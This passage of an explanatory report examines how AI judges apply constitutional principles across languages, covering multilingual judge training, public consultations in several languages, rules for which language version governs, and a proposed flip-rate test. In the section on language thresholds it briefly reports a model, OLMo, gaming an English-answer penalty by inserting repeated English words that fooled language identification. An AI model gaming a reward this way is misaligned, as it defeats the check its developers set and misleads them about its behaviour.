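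Each item requires four translations and at least four judgments, or about a dozen if it goes through all three rounds. A dataset the size of Anthropic's in 2022, with 182,831 comparisons, would need between about 730,000 and 2.2 million judgments. The researchers suggest using the results to train a cheaper judge.

### Setting thresholds by language

If a judge gives higher scores in some languages, a developer can set a different pass mark for each language. This requires identifying the language correctly, which is harder for text that mixes languages and may become harder during training. When Egashira and colleagues penalised answers in English, the model OLMo learned to avoid the penalty by inserting repeated English words that caused language-identification errors, not by switching to another language.

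### Training judges on many languages

Another option is to improve the judge. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, researchers translated 100,000 graded responses into Spanish and Basque. They trained small judges on one language or on all three, keeping the rubrics in English. The table shows the average correlation between the judges' grades and the reference grades.

| Training | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Basque |
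|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English only | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish only | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque only | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training judges on all three languages instead of only English reduced the difference between their English and Basque correlations from 0.204 to 0.027. Part of this reduction came from a drop of 0.047 in the English correlation. The judges trained on all three languages also had three times as many examples, which may explain some of the improvement in Spanish and Basque.

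The benefits were less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on all three languages, a 70-billion-parameter judge's correlation with human grades fell from 0.594 to 0.440 in English and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. The gap between the languages shrank only because the correlation fell more in English. The judge's harmlessness grades were among those that became less accurate, which is a concern for anyone training a judge to apply a constitution.

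Starting with a model that already knows the language may be a better use of effort than translating the training data. A model specialised in Basque that learned to judge from English examples reached a correlation of 0.760 in Basque, compared with 0.717 for a general model trained on Basque translations.

Training on translated grades still teaches the judge to follow decisions made in English. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *BABELSAFE* by building rules and examples separately in each language. They used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions, then had models write test cases in each document's language, with no translation at any stage. They trained guard models called BabelGuard on these cases. The larger model had the highest F1 among the guard models tested on their benchmark, and the highest average F1 on six existing multilingual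 benchmarks.

Localisation uses different rules for different places, so it gives up agreement as a goal. A French rule and a Japanese rule may come from different laws, so different verdicts may both be right. Language alone isn't enough to choose the rule. Zhao and colleagues, for example, keep separate rules for French in France and French in Canada. Their labels aren't free of biases that models share, because five language models assigned them and the researchers kept a case only if at least four agreed. On a sample, human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

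### Adding worked examples

A developer can also add examples to a principle to show the judge how to apply it. Han and Kim gave each criterion one example that met it and one that violated it. For double negatives, agreement between judges from different companies rose from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.56 under the Korean criteria and from 0.78 to 0.85 under the English ones. The examples didn't narrow the gap between the two versions.

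Examples make every prompt longer, and they need translating and checking too. They can also lead the judge to apply a principle too narrowly, if it looks for cases that resemble the examples instead of applying the general rule. Two examples about social media, for instance, might not help the judge apply a privacy principle to the case of the neighbour's sister.

Rewriting the criterion helped much more than adding examples. On the same constructed cases, the Korean judges' kappa was 0.83 when the criterion was a plain requirement and 0.51 when it was the equivalent double negative. The gap between Korean and English was also much smaller for plain requirements (0.83 against 0.89). Simplifying the principle before translating it takes little work and doesn't make one language the standard for another.

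None of these remedies has worked equally well for every judge and language. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the judge and prompt together in each language before using them, and argue that poor results in low-resource languages don't justify leaving those languages out.

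## Public consultations held in many languages

Most of these methods assume the developer starts with a finished principle in English. When members of the public write principles in several languages, there may be no English original, and the wording can change several times before any judge reads it.

### From a participant's statement to a principle

Here is an invented example. Someone taking part in a consultation writes in Spanish, "La IA no debe meterse en la vida privada de la gente", roughly that AI mustn't pry into people's private lives. The statement then goes through these steps:

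1. A translation program puts it into English so that other participants can vote on it. *Meterse en* can mean prying or meddling, and the program writes "AI must not interfere in people's private lives". This could also cover unwanted advice about a marriage.
2. Spanish speakers vote on the original and English speakers vote on the translation. The organisers add the votes together.
3. The organisers merge the statement with a similar one, "AI should keep users' information private", and write "AI should respect users' privacy".
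4. They reword this for the judge as "Choose the response that most respects the user's privacy".
5. A translator puts the finished principle into Spanish.

None of these steps looks unreasonable, but the principle no longer protects the neighbour who stopped coming to the card game, because she isn't the user. It would give little help to a judge comparing the two pieces of advice about her. Nobody voted on the final sentence, and a check of the last translation would find nothing wrong, because the meaning had already changed in the English that the Spanish matches.

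### Anthropic's American consultation

The same kind of drift can occur within one language. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people add statements and vote on one another's.

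Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements. They also rewrote some unclear ones, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The original would also cover a crude message a user wants to send to a colleague, but the new version mentions only users.

The organisers then chose the statements with the broadest support. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. For each statement s, the organisers multiplied the estimated shares of each group that would agree:

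GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC) and took them from the top until they had 95 different ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cutoff at a GAC score of 0.723.

Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. Finally, the team reworded all the statements for the judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two rude responses would both fail the original standard, but under the new wording the judge picks the less rude one.

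Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording statements could all make the principles less faithful to what people wanted. They tried to limit this by changing as few words as possible. Participants voted on the original statements but not on the finished principles.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

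Holding a consultation in several languages would make each of these steps harder. Moderators who work from English translations would probably treat a statement about *privacidad* and one about *intimidad* as duplicates, since both words translate as "privacy". Translation can also change which statements qualify. Suppose the two groups are English and Spanish speakers, and 90% of the English speakers and 85% of the Spanish speakers agree with a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so it passes. If a clumsy translation lowers the Spanish figure to 78%, the score drops to 0.702 and the statement fails.

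The opposite error is harder to notice. People who would have rejected the original may vote for a vague translation of it, and the organisers would then record a consensus that doesn't exist.

The cutoff also wouldn't suit a consultation with more language groups. If eight groups each agree at a rate of 90%, the product of their agreement rates is only 0.43. An alternative is to rank each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, which would still be 90%.

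### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a consultation in Hebrew, Arabic and English that used this lowest-agreement measure. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 peacebuilders took part in online dialogues organised with the Alliance for Middle East Peace. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, then a joint one with about 120 people. Their statements were meant for world leaders and residents of the region, not for an AI judge, but the organisers had to solve the same translation problems.

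The organisers drafted the questions for the joint dialogue in English, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers refine the translations. Google Translate also translated each statement that participants wrote into the other two languages during the live session, but people voted on these translations before anyone had reviewed them. The organisers told participants about this and asked them to write clearly and concisely.

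A language model then condensed the most widely supported statements into a few well-worded ones in all three languages. Native speakers checked these against each other and against the original statements. Representatives of each side reviewed the texts, and the participants held a final vote. At least 84% of each group agreed with each of the ten statements the organisers published.

The final vote is an important safeguard that the American consultation lacked, because participants can reject a statement that the model or a reviewer has distorted. But each participant may read only one language version, so the vote can't show whether everyone agreed to the same thing.

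Some differences remained after the review:

- The English version of one demand asks for a fund to build foundations for a "comprehensive" solution. The Hebrew asks for a long-term solution, and the Arabic for one that is both comprehensive and long-term.
- On the occupation and the expansion of settlements, the English and Arabic versions "demand" an end. The Hebrew verb is closer to "call for".
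- The English and Hebrew versions of another statement tell people that they must recognise both peoples' right of self-determination. The Arabic has only "recognition of the right", with no "must".

These differences may not have affected the votes, and a reader would probably think the versions in each set express the same position. An AI judge could still treat them differently. Suppose someone turned the first demand into a principle for comparing peace plans. Plan A settles every dispute but expires after five years, while plan B leaves some disputes open but lasts for decades. The version that says "comprehensive" favours plan A, and the version that says "long-term" favours plan B.

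The organisers also tested which language to use in the prompts and examples for the model that wrote the statements. Native speakers compared the results without knowing how each set was produced, and they always preferred those from prompts and examples in their own language. This is compatible with the evidence that AI judges often do better with English criteria, because writing a statement that sounds natural in Arabic is a different task from applying a rule consistently. An organiser could reasonably use Arabic prompts for writing and an English principle for judging. The tests were small, and Konya and colleagues give no figures.

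Discussion sometimes resolved ambiguities that translation couldn't. One of the Israeli group's red lines was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed it, some worried that it would prevent anyone from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable. A more literal translation wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the uncertainty was about what "justification" covered.

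### The Swiss AI Charter

Switzerland has four national languages, German, French, Italian and Romansh, but the Swiss AI Charter of August 2025 is in English. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the country's two federal institutes of technology, wrote the charter's eleven articles to guide Apertus, an open language model. The articles draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and multilingualism.

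The public had a much smaller role here than in the American consultation. The developers wrote the charter first, then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. The results include only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with a given article, or 90.8% when neutral answers are included in the total.

The published survey questions are also in English, and the developers mention no translation, so respondents probably read the charter in English. That would leave out many residents. Each article contains at least three clauses, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people agreed with every clause or would apply it the same way.

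The judge's prompt is also in English. For the first version of Apertus, the developers collected 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects and had several models answer them. A judge, Qwen3-32B, read the whole charter and graded each response from 1 to 9, then compared the five highest-scoring responses in pairs. The developers trained Apertus on the results. By May 2026, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) described a process with several open-weight judges and no direct human feedback. Schlag, who co-leads the project, presented the charter as the developers' "current view".

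The survey, the charter and the judge's instructions were all in English, so translating a principle could not have changed a verdict. But some of the prompts came from a multilingual collection, so the judge probably applied the English charter to responses in other languages, which could also affect its verdicts. A German-speaking resident would also have to read English to find out what the judge was told.

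The developers plan to open the charter to wider public participation. They have renamed it the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), which announced the model's July 2026 version. If the public helps revise the charter in four languages, the developers will have to decide which language version the judge should follow.

They could also hold a separate consultation in each language region. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals in November 2025. Separate consultations avoid most translation during the discussion, but someone still has to combine the regions' proposals.

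### Consultations in dozens of countries

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs multinational consultations called Global Dialogues. They are meant to steer both AI policy and model development, according to the project's *Global Dialogues* page. In the first pilot, 1,200 participants from 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that six dialogues in 2025 involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries and used AI for some of the translation.

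These dialogues use Remesh, the platform from the Israeli–Palestinian project. Prolific, which recruits the participants, describes translating the questions into seven languages with software and human "cultural adaptation". Human review is welcome, but adaptation can change a question's content. The European Social Survey allows such changes, known as localisation, only with central approval. Organisers who adapt a question for a particular country should publish what they changed.

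Before the first dialogue launched worldwide, a pilot with 20 people checked the timing, question order and technology. With eight languages, that averages two or three people per language, too few to find out how speakers of each language understood the questions.

Translating the participants' own answers is a much larger task. A typical dialogue on Remesh has around ten open questions. If 1,200 people answer ten questions each, and software translates every answer into seven other languages, it produces 84,000 translations. Reviewing all of them would be expensive. Organisers could instead have native speakers check the few answers that might become principles, then ask participants to vote again on the corrected versions.

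People in the same room can sort out some misunderstandings as they talk. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes an assembly in Luxembourg where people spoke French, English and Luxembourgish, and one participant quietly interpreted between French and Turkish for a neighbour. This help makes it easier to take part, but leaves no record for organisers to check later.

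### Which version governs

Careful drafting won't remove every difference between language versions, so organisers also need a rule for the ones that remain. Two of the obvious options appear in Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, which makes every authenticated language version equally authoritative unless the parties choose one to prevail. The third option is to let each public have its own version.

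The table applies these rules to the invented principle about peace plans.

| Rule | Result for plans A and B | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One governing language | If English governs, "comprehensive" favours A everywhere | Hebrew speakers voted for something else |
| Equally authentic versions | Someone has to reconcile the versions before the judge can choose | This takes time and multilingual staff |
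| Separate local versions | A under the English version, B under the Hebrew | The organisers must decide whose version applies to whom |

**One governing language** is the simplest rule to operate. The developer can give the judge the version in that language, usually English, and treat the others as translations for reference only. This makes sense for a constitution that a company writes itself. It is harder to defend after a public consultation, because people who voted on the Hebrew text may have a matter decided against them over a difference between the versions that they never saw. Organisers who choose this rule should announce it before the vote.

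Making all language versions equally authentic treats participants more equally. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters presume that a treaty's terms mean the same in every authentic version. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation can't remove, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose.

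The European Union works similarly. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that interpreting a provision of Community law involves comparing its language versions, which are all equally authentic. It added that even when the versions agree, a legal term may have a different meaning in Community law than in a member state's own law. The same caution applies to a word like "privacy" in a constitution for AI, because a judge may give it the meaning it has in ordinary Spanish or English.

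In an earlier case, *Stauder* (1969), the court compared the language versions of a Commission decision that let people on welfare buy butter at a reduced price with a coupon. In the German version and one other, the coupon had to show the person's name. The others only required it to refer to the person concerned. A man in Ulm objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper. The court considered all the versions and the purpose of the scheme, and chose the less intrusive reading because it was enough to prevent misuse.

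The European Court of Justice doesn't give a language version of a law less weight when fewer people use it. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), it rejected an argument that the Danish and Greek texts could be ignored because Denmark and Greece had small populations. In a consultation, an equivalent rule would stop organisers from dismissing a problem in the Yoruba version on the grounds that few participants used it.

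This comparison is limited because a court can hear arguments about one sentence for months and explain its decision, while an AI judge may produce hundreds of thousands of labels with no appeal. Asking an AI judge to reconcile all the language versions is untested, and a majority vote across languages can make verdicts less accurate. People therefore have to reconcile the versions in the text before training begins.

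Canada's federal government tries to prevent conflicts between the English and French versions of its laws by drafting both at the same time. Two drafters, one for each language, work together, and neither version is a translation of the other. If an English phrase has no good French equivalent, they can change the English. The two versions still sometimes differ. In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the English text of a money-laundering offence ended a list of acts with a broad phrase covering other dealings that the French text lacked. The Supreme Court of Canada applied the narrower meaning that both versions shared.

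Parallel drafting would suit a consultation because the people who can explain what a statement meant are still available. The Israeli–Palestinian organisers were already close to doing this. In their joint letter to world leaders, they ask for a "comprehensive long-term solution", which combines the English and Hebrew wordings. The work continues after the first version. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory "Living AI Constitution" for national models and compares it with Anthropic's constitution, which has changed over time. Each amendment to a long constitution in eight languages would require matching changes in all eight.

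With **separate local versions**, each public adopts its own text, and the differences are intended, so they don't need to be reconciled. It is hard to decide which text applies, since a user's language doesn't reveal their country and many people use a chatbot in a language other than their own. A preference model trained on several versions will also average the conflicting labels unless it receives the country or the version along with the responses.

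When people adopt a principle together in several languages, it seems best to treat every version as equally binding, though the judge doesn't have to read them all. A developer could prompt the judge in English because it performs better that way, and still treat the Hebrew text as equally binding. If the judge's verdicts then differ from what Hebrew speakers understand their text to mean, the developer can't dismiss the difference as a translation error and has to reconsider the English text.

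A later EU case suggests how much checking is reasonable. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a national court needn't examine every language version, but must bear in mind the differences between them that it knows about. By that standard, an AI developer wouldn't have to judge every training example in eight languages, but couldn't ignore a conflict that a participant or a test had found.

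### Uniform or local verdicts

Even when a principle's text matches across languages, people may disagree about whether a judge should reach the same verdict for everyone. The main reason for uniform verdicts is equal treatment. If the principle protects privacy, a person shouldn't get less protection because someone asked about her in Hindi. Participants may also have accepted a principle only because it binds everyone. An Israeli and a Palestinian who both agree to condemn violence would have reason to feel misled if the judge applied the Hebrew version more leniently.

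Equal treatment sometimes requires different answers, as supporters of local verdicts point out. A Japanese user with chest pain needs Japan's emergency number, and a response that is polite in English can be rude in Japanese. A single principle can allow for these differences. For example, the rule "Give the emergency number for the user's country" produces different answers in Brazil and Japan. The Swiss charter has a clause of this sort, under which the AI must not treat one region's rules as universal.

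The argument for local verdicts is stronger when publics disagree about the rule itself. Huang and colleagues expect consultations in other countries to produce different principles from the American ones. In practice, a uniform rule may also be an English-speaking country's rule. If Spanish participants think that searching a neighbour's public posts is worse than asking her sister, it isn't obvious why an American majority should overrule them.

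Such a disagreement can justify a separate Spanish principle, but not letting the outcome depend on how the judge happens to react to Spanish. The evidence that a model takes on the values of a language's speakers is weak. When a translation changes a verdict, there is usually no reason to believe anyone wanted the change.

Local verdicts also make mistakes easier to excuse, because if a developer accepts any difference between languages as cultural, a mistranslated principle can go unnoticed for years. If the verdict depends on language alone, users can also switch languages to get the answer they prefer. Using the person's location instead would prevent some of this switching, but the developer would have to collect that location, and the rules would change for anyone who moved abroad.

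The better default for a jointly adopted principle is therefore the same verdict in every language, except where people have written down and approved an exception. Anyone who wants a local rule then has to get it approved, which may be unfair to small groups with little influence over the consultation. Organisers can reduce this unfairness by asking each language group whether it wants an exception.

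### A test before the final vote

Organisers could find many of these problems before training by giving a judge every version of each principle. No consultation described here has done this, so what follows is a proposal based on the experiments with AI judges.

1. The organisers complete all the language versions and write down any intended local differences.
2. They collect pairs of responses to which the principle clearly matters. Participants can suggest situations, which would help to cover cases that a developer in another country wouldn't think of.
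3. An AI judge chooses between the same responses under every version. Only the principle's language changes. The judge sees each pair in both orders and repeats every judgment.
4. For each principle and translation, the organisers compare the flip rate with the repeat noise.
5. They check the wording of principles with too many flips, and return the unresolved ones to participants.
6. They test the revised versions on new pairs, and participants vote on the final text.

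The number of pairs depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. Let p₁ be the flip rate with the translation, p₂ the repeat noise and p̄ their average. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of pairs in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Flip rate with the translation | Repeat noise | Pairs in each condition |
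|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | about 110 |
| 12% | 7% | about 540 |
| 10% | 7% | about 1,350 |

The formula assumes independent samples, so distinguishing 12% from 7% would take 540 pairs judged under both versions and another 540 judged twice under the same version. Using the same 540 pairs for both comparisons is more practical. Because close calls tend to flip in either comparison, reusing the pairs usually makes the difference easier to detect, so 540 is a conservative estimate. The two orders of one pair aren't independent, so they count as one pair.

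Testing twenty principles in eight languages would take 345,600 judgments if each principle had 540 pairs and each pair were judged in both orders in each of two runs. A smaller organisation could start with 110 pairs per principle, which would be enough to find a reversed meaning or another serious error.

Comparing one version with seven others for twenty principles means 140 comparisons. Even if no translation had any effect, about three or four would show a significant excess of flips by chance. Organisers can retest the principles flagged this way on new pairs before asking anyone to rewrite them.

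A judge can have a low flip rate without using the principle, for example by always choosing the longer response. To check for this, organisers can include a reversed version of the principle in each language, such as "choose the response that most invades privacy", which should reverse most of the clear choices. If it reverses most of them in English but few in Yoruba, the Yoruba text probably has little effect on the judge's choices, and their agreement with the English ones is weak evidence that the judge applies the principle the same way in both languages.

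#### Returning principles to participants

At a flip rate of 12%, about 65 of the 540 pairs would have different verdicts. Repeat noise of 7% would account for around 38 of them, so showing participants every flipped pair would waste much of their time. The useful pairs are those where the judge makes the same choice every time in English, in both orders and both runs, and the other choice every time in Spanish.

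Participants should read the principle in their own language and choose between the two responses, without seeing what the judge decided. What the organisers do next depends on their answers:

- If Spanish and English speakers mostly choose the same response, the disagreement comes from the judge. The organisers can try a simpler wording, or prompt the judge with the version that matches people's choices.
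- If the two groups choose differently, bilingual reviewers should compare the texts first. A difference such as *privacidad* against *intimidad* can be corrected, and both groups can then choose again.
- If the groups still differ after the correction, they probably disagree about the principle itself. They can discuss a more precise rule, adopt separate local rules or drop the principle.
- If each group is split about evenly, the pair is a close call and tells the organisers little about the translation.

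The third result is quite likely, though it would be uncomfortable after a vote with 90% support. Konya and colleagues point out that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Huang and colleagues likewise expect people to agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest that showing participants examples of a model's behaviour could have helped, and the flipped pairs would provide such examples.

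The organisers should publish the versions, the pairs and the flip rates along with the final text. A developer that adopts the principles can then repeat the test with its own judge. It would need to do this because two judges can react to the same translation in opposite ways.
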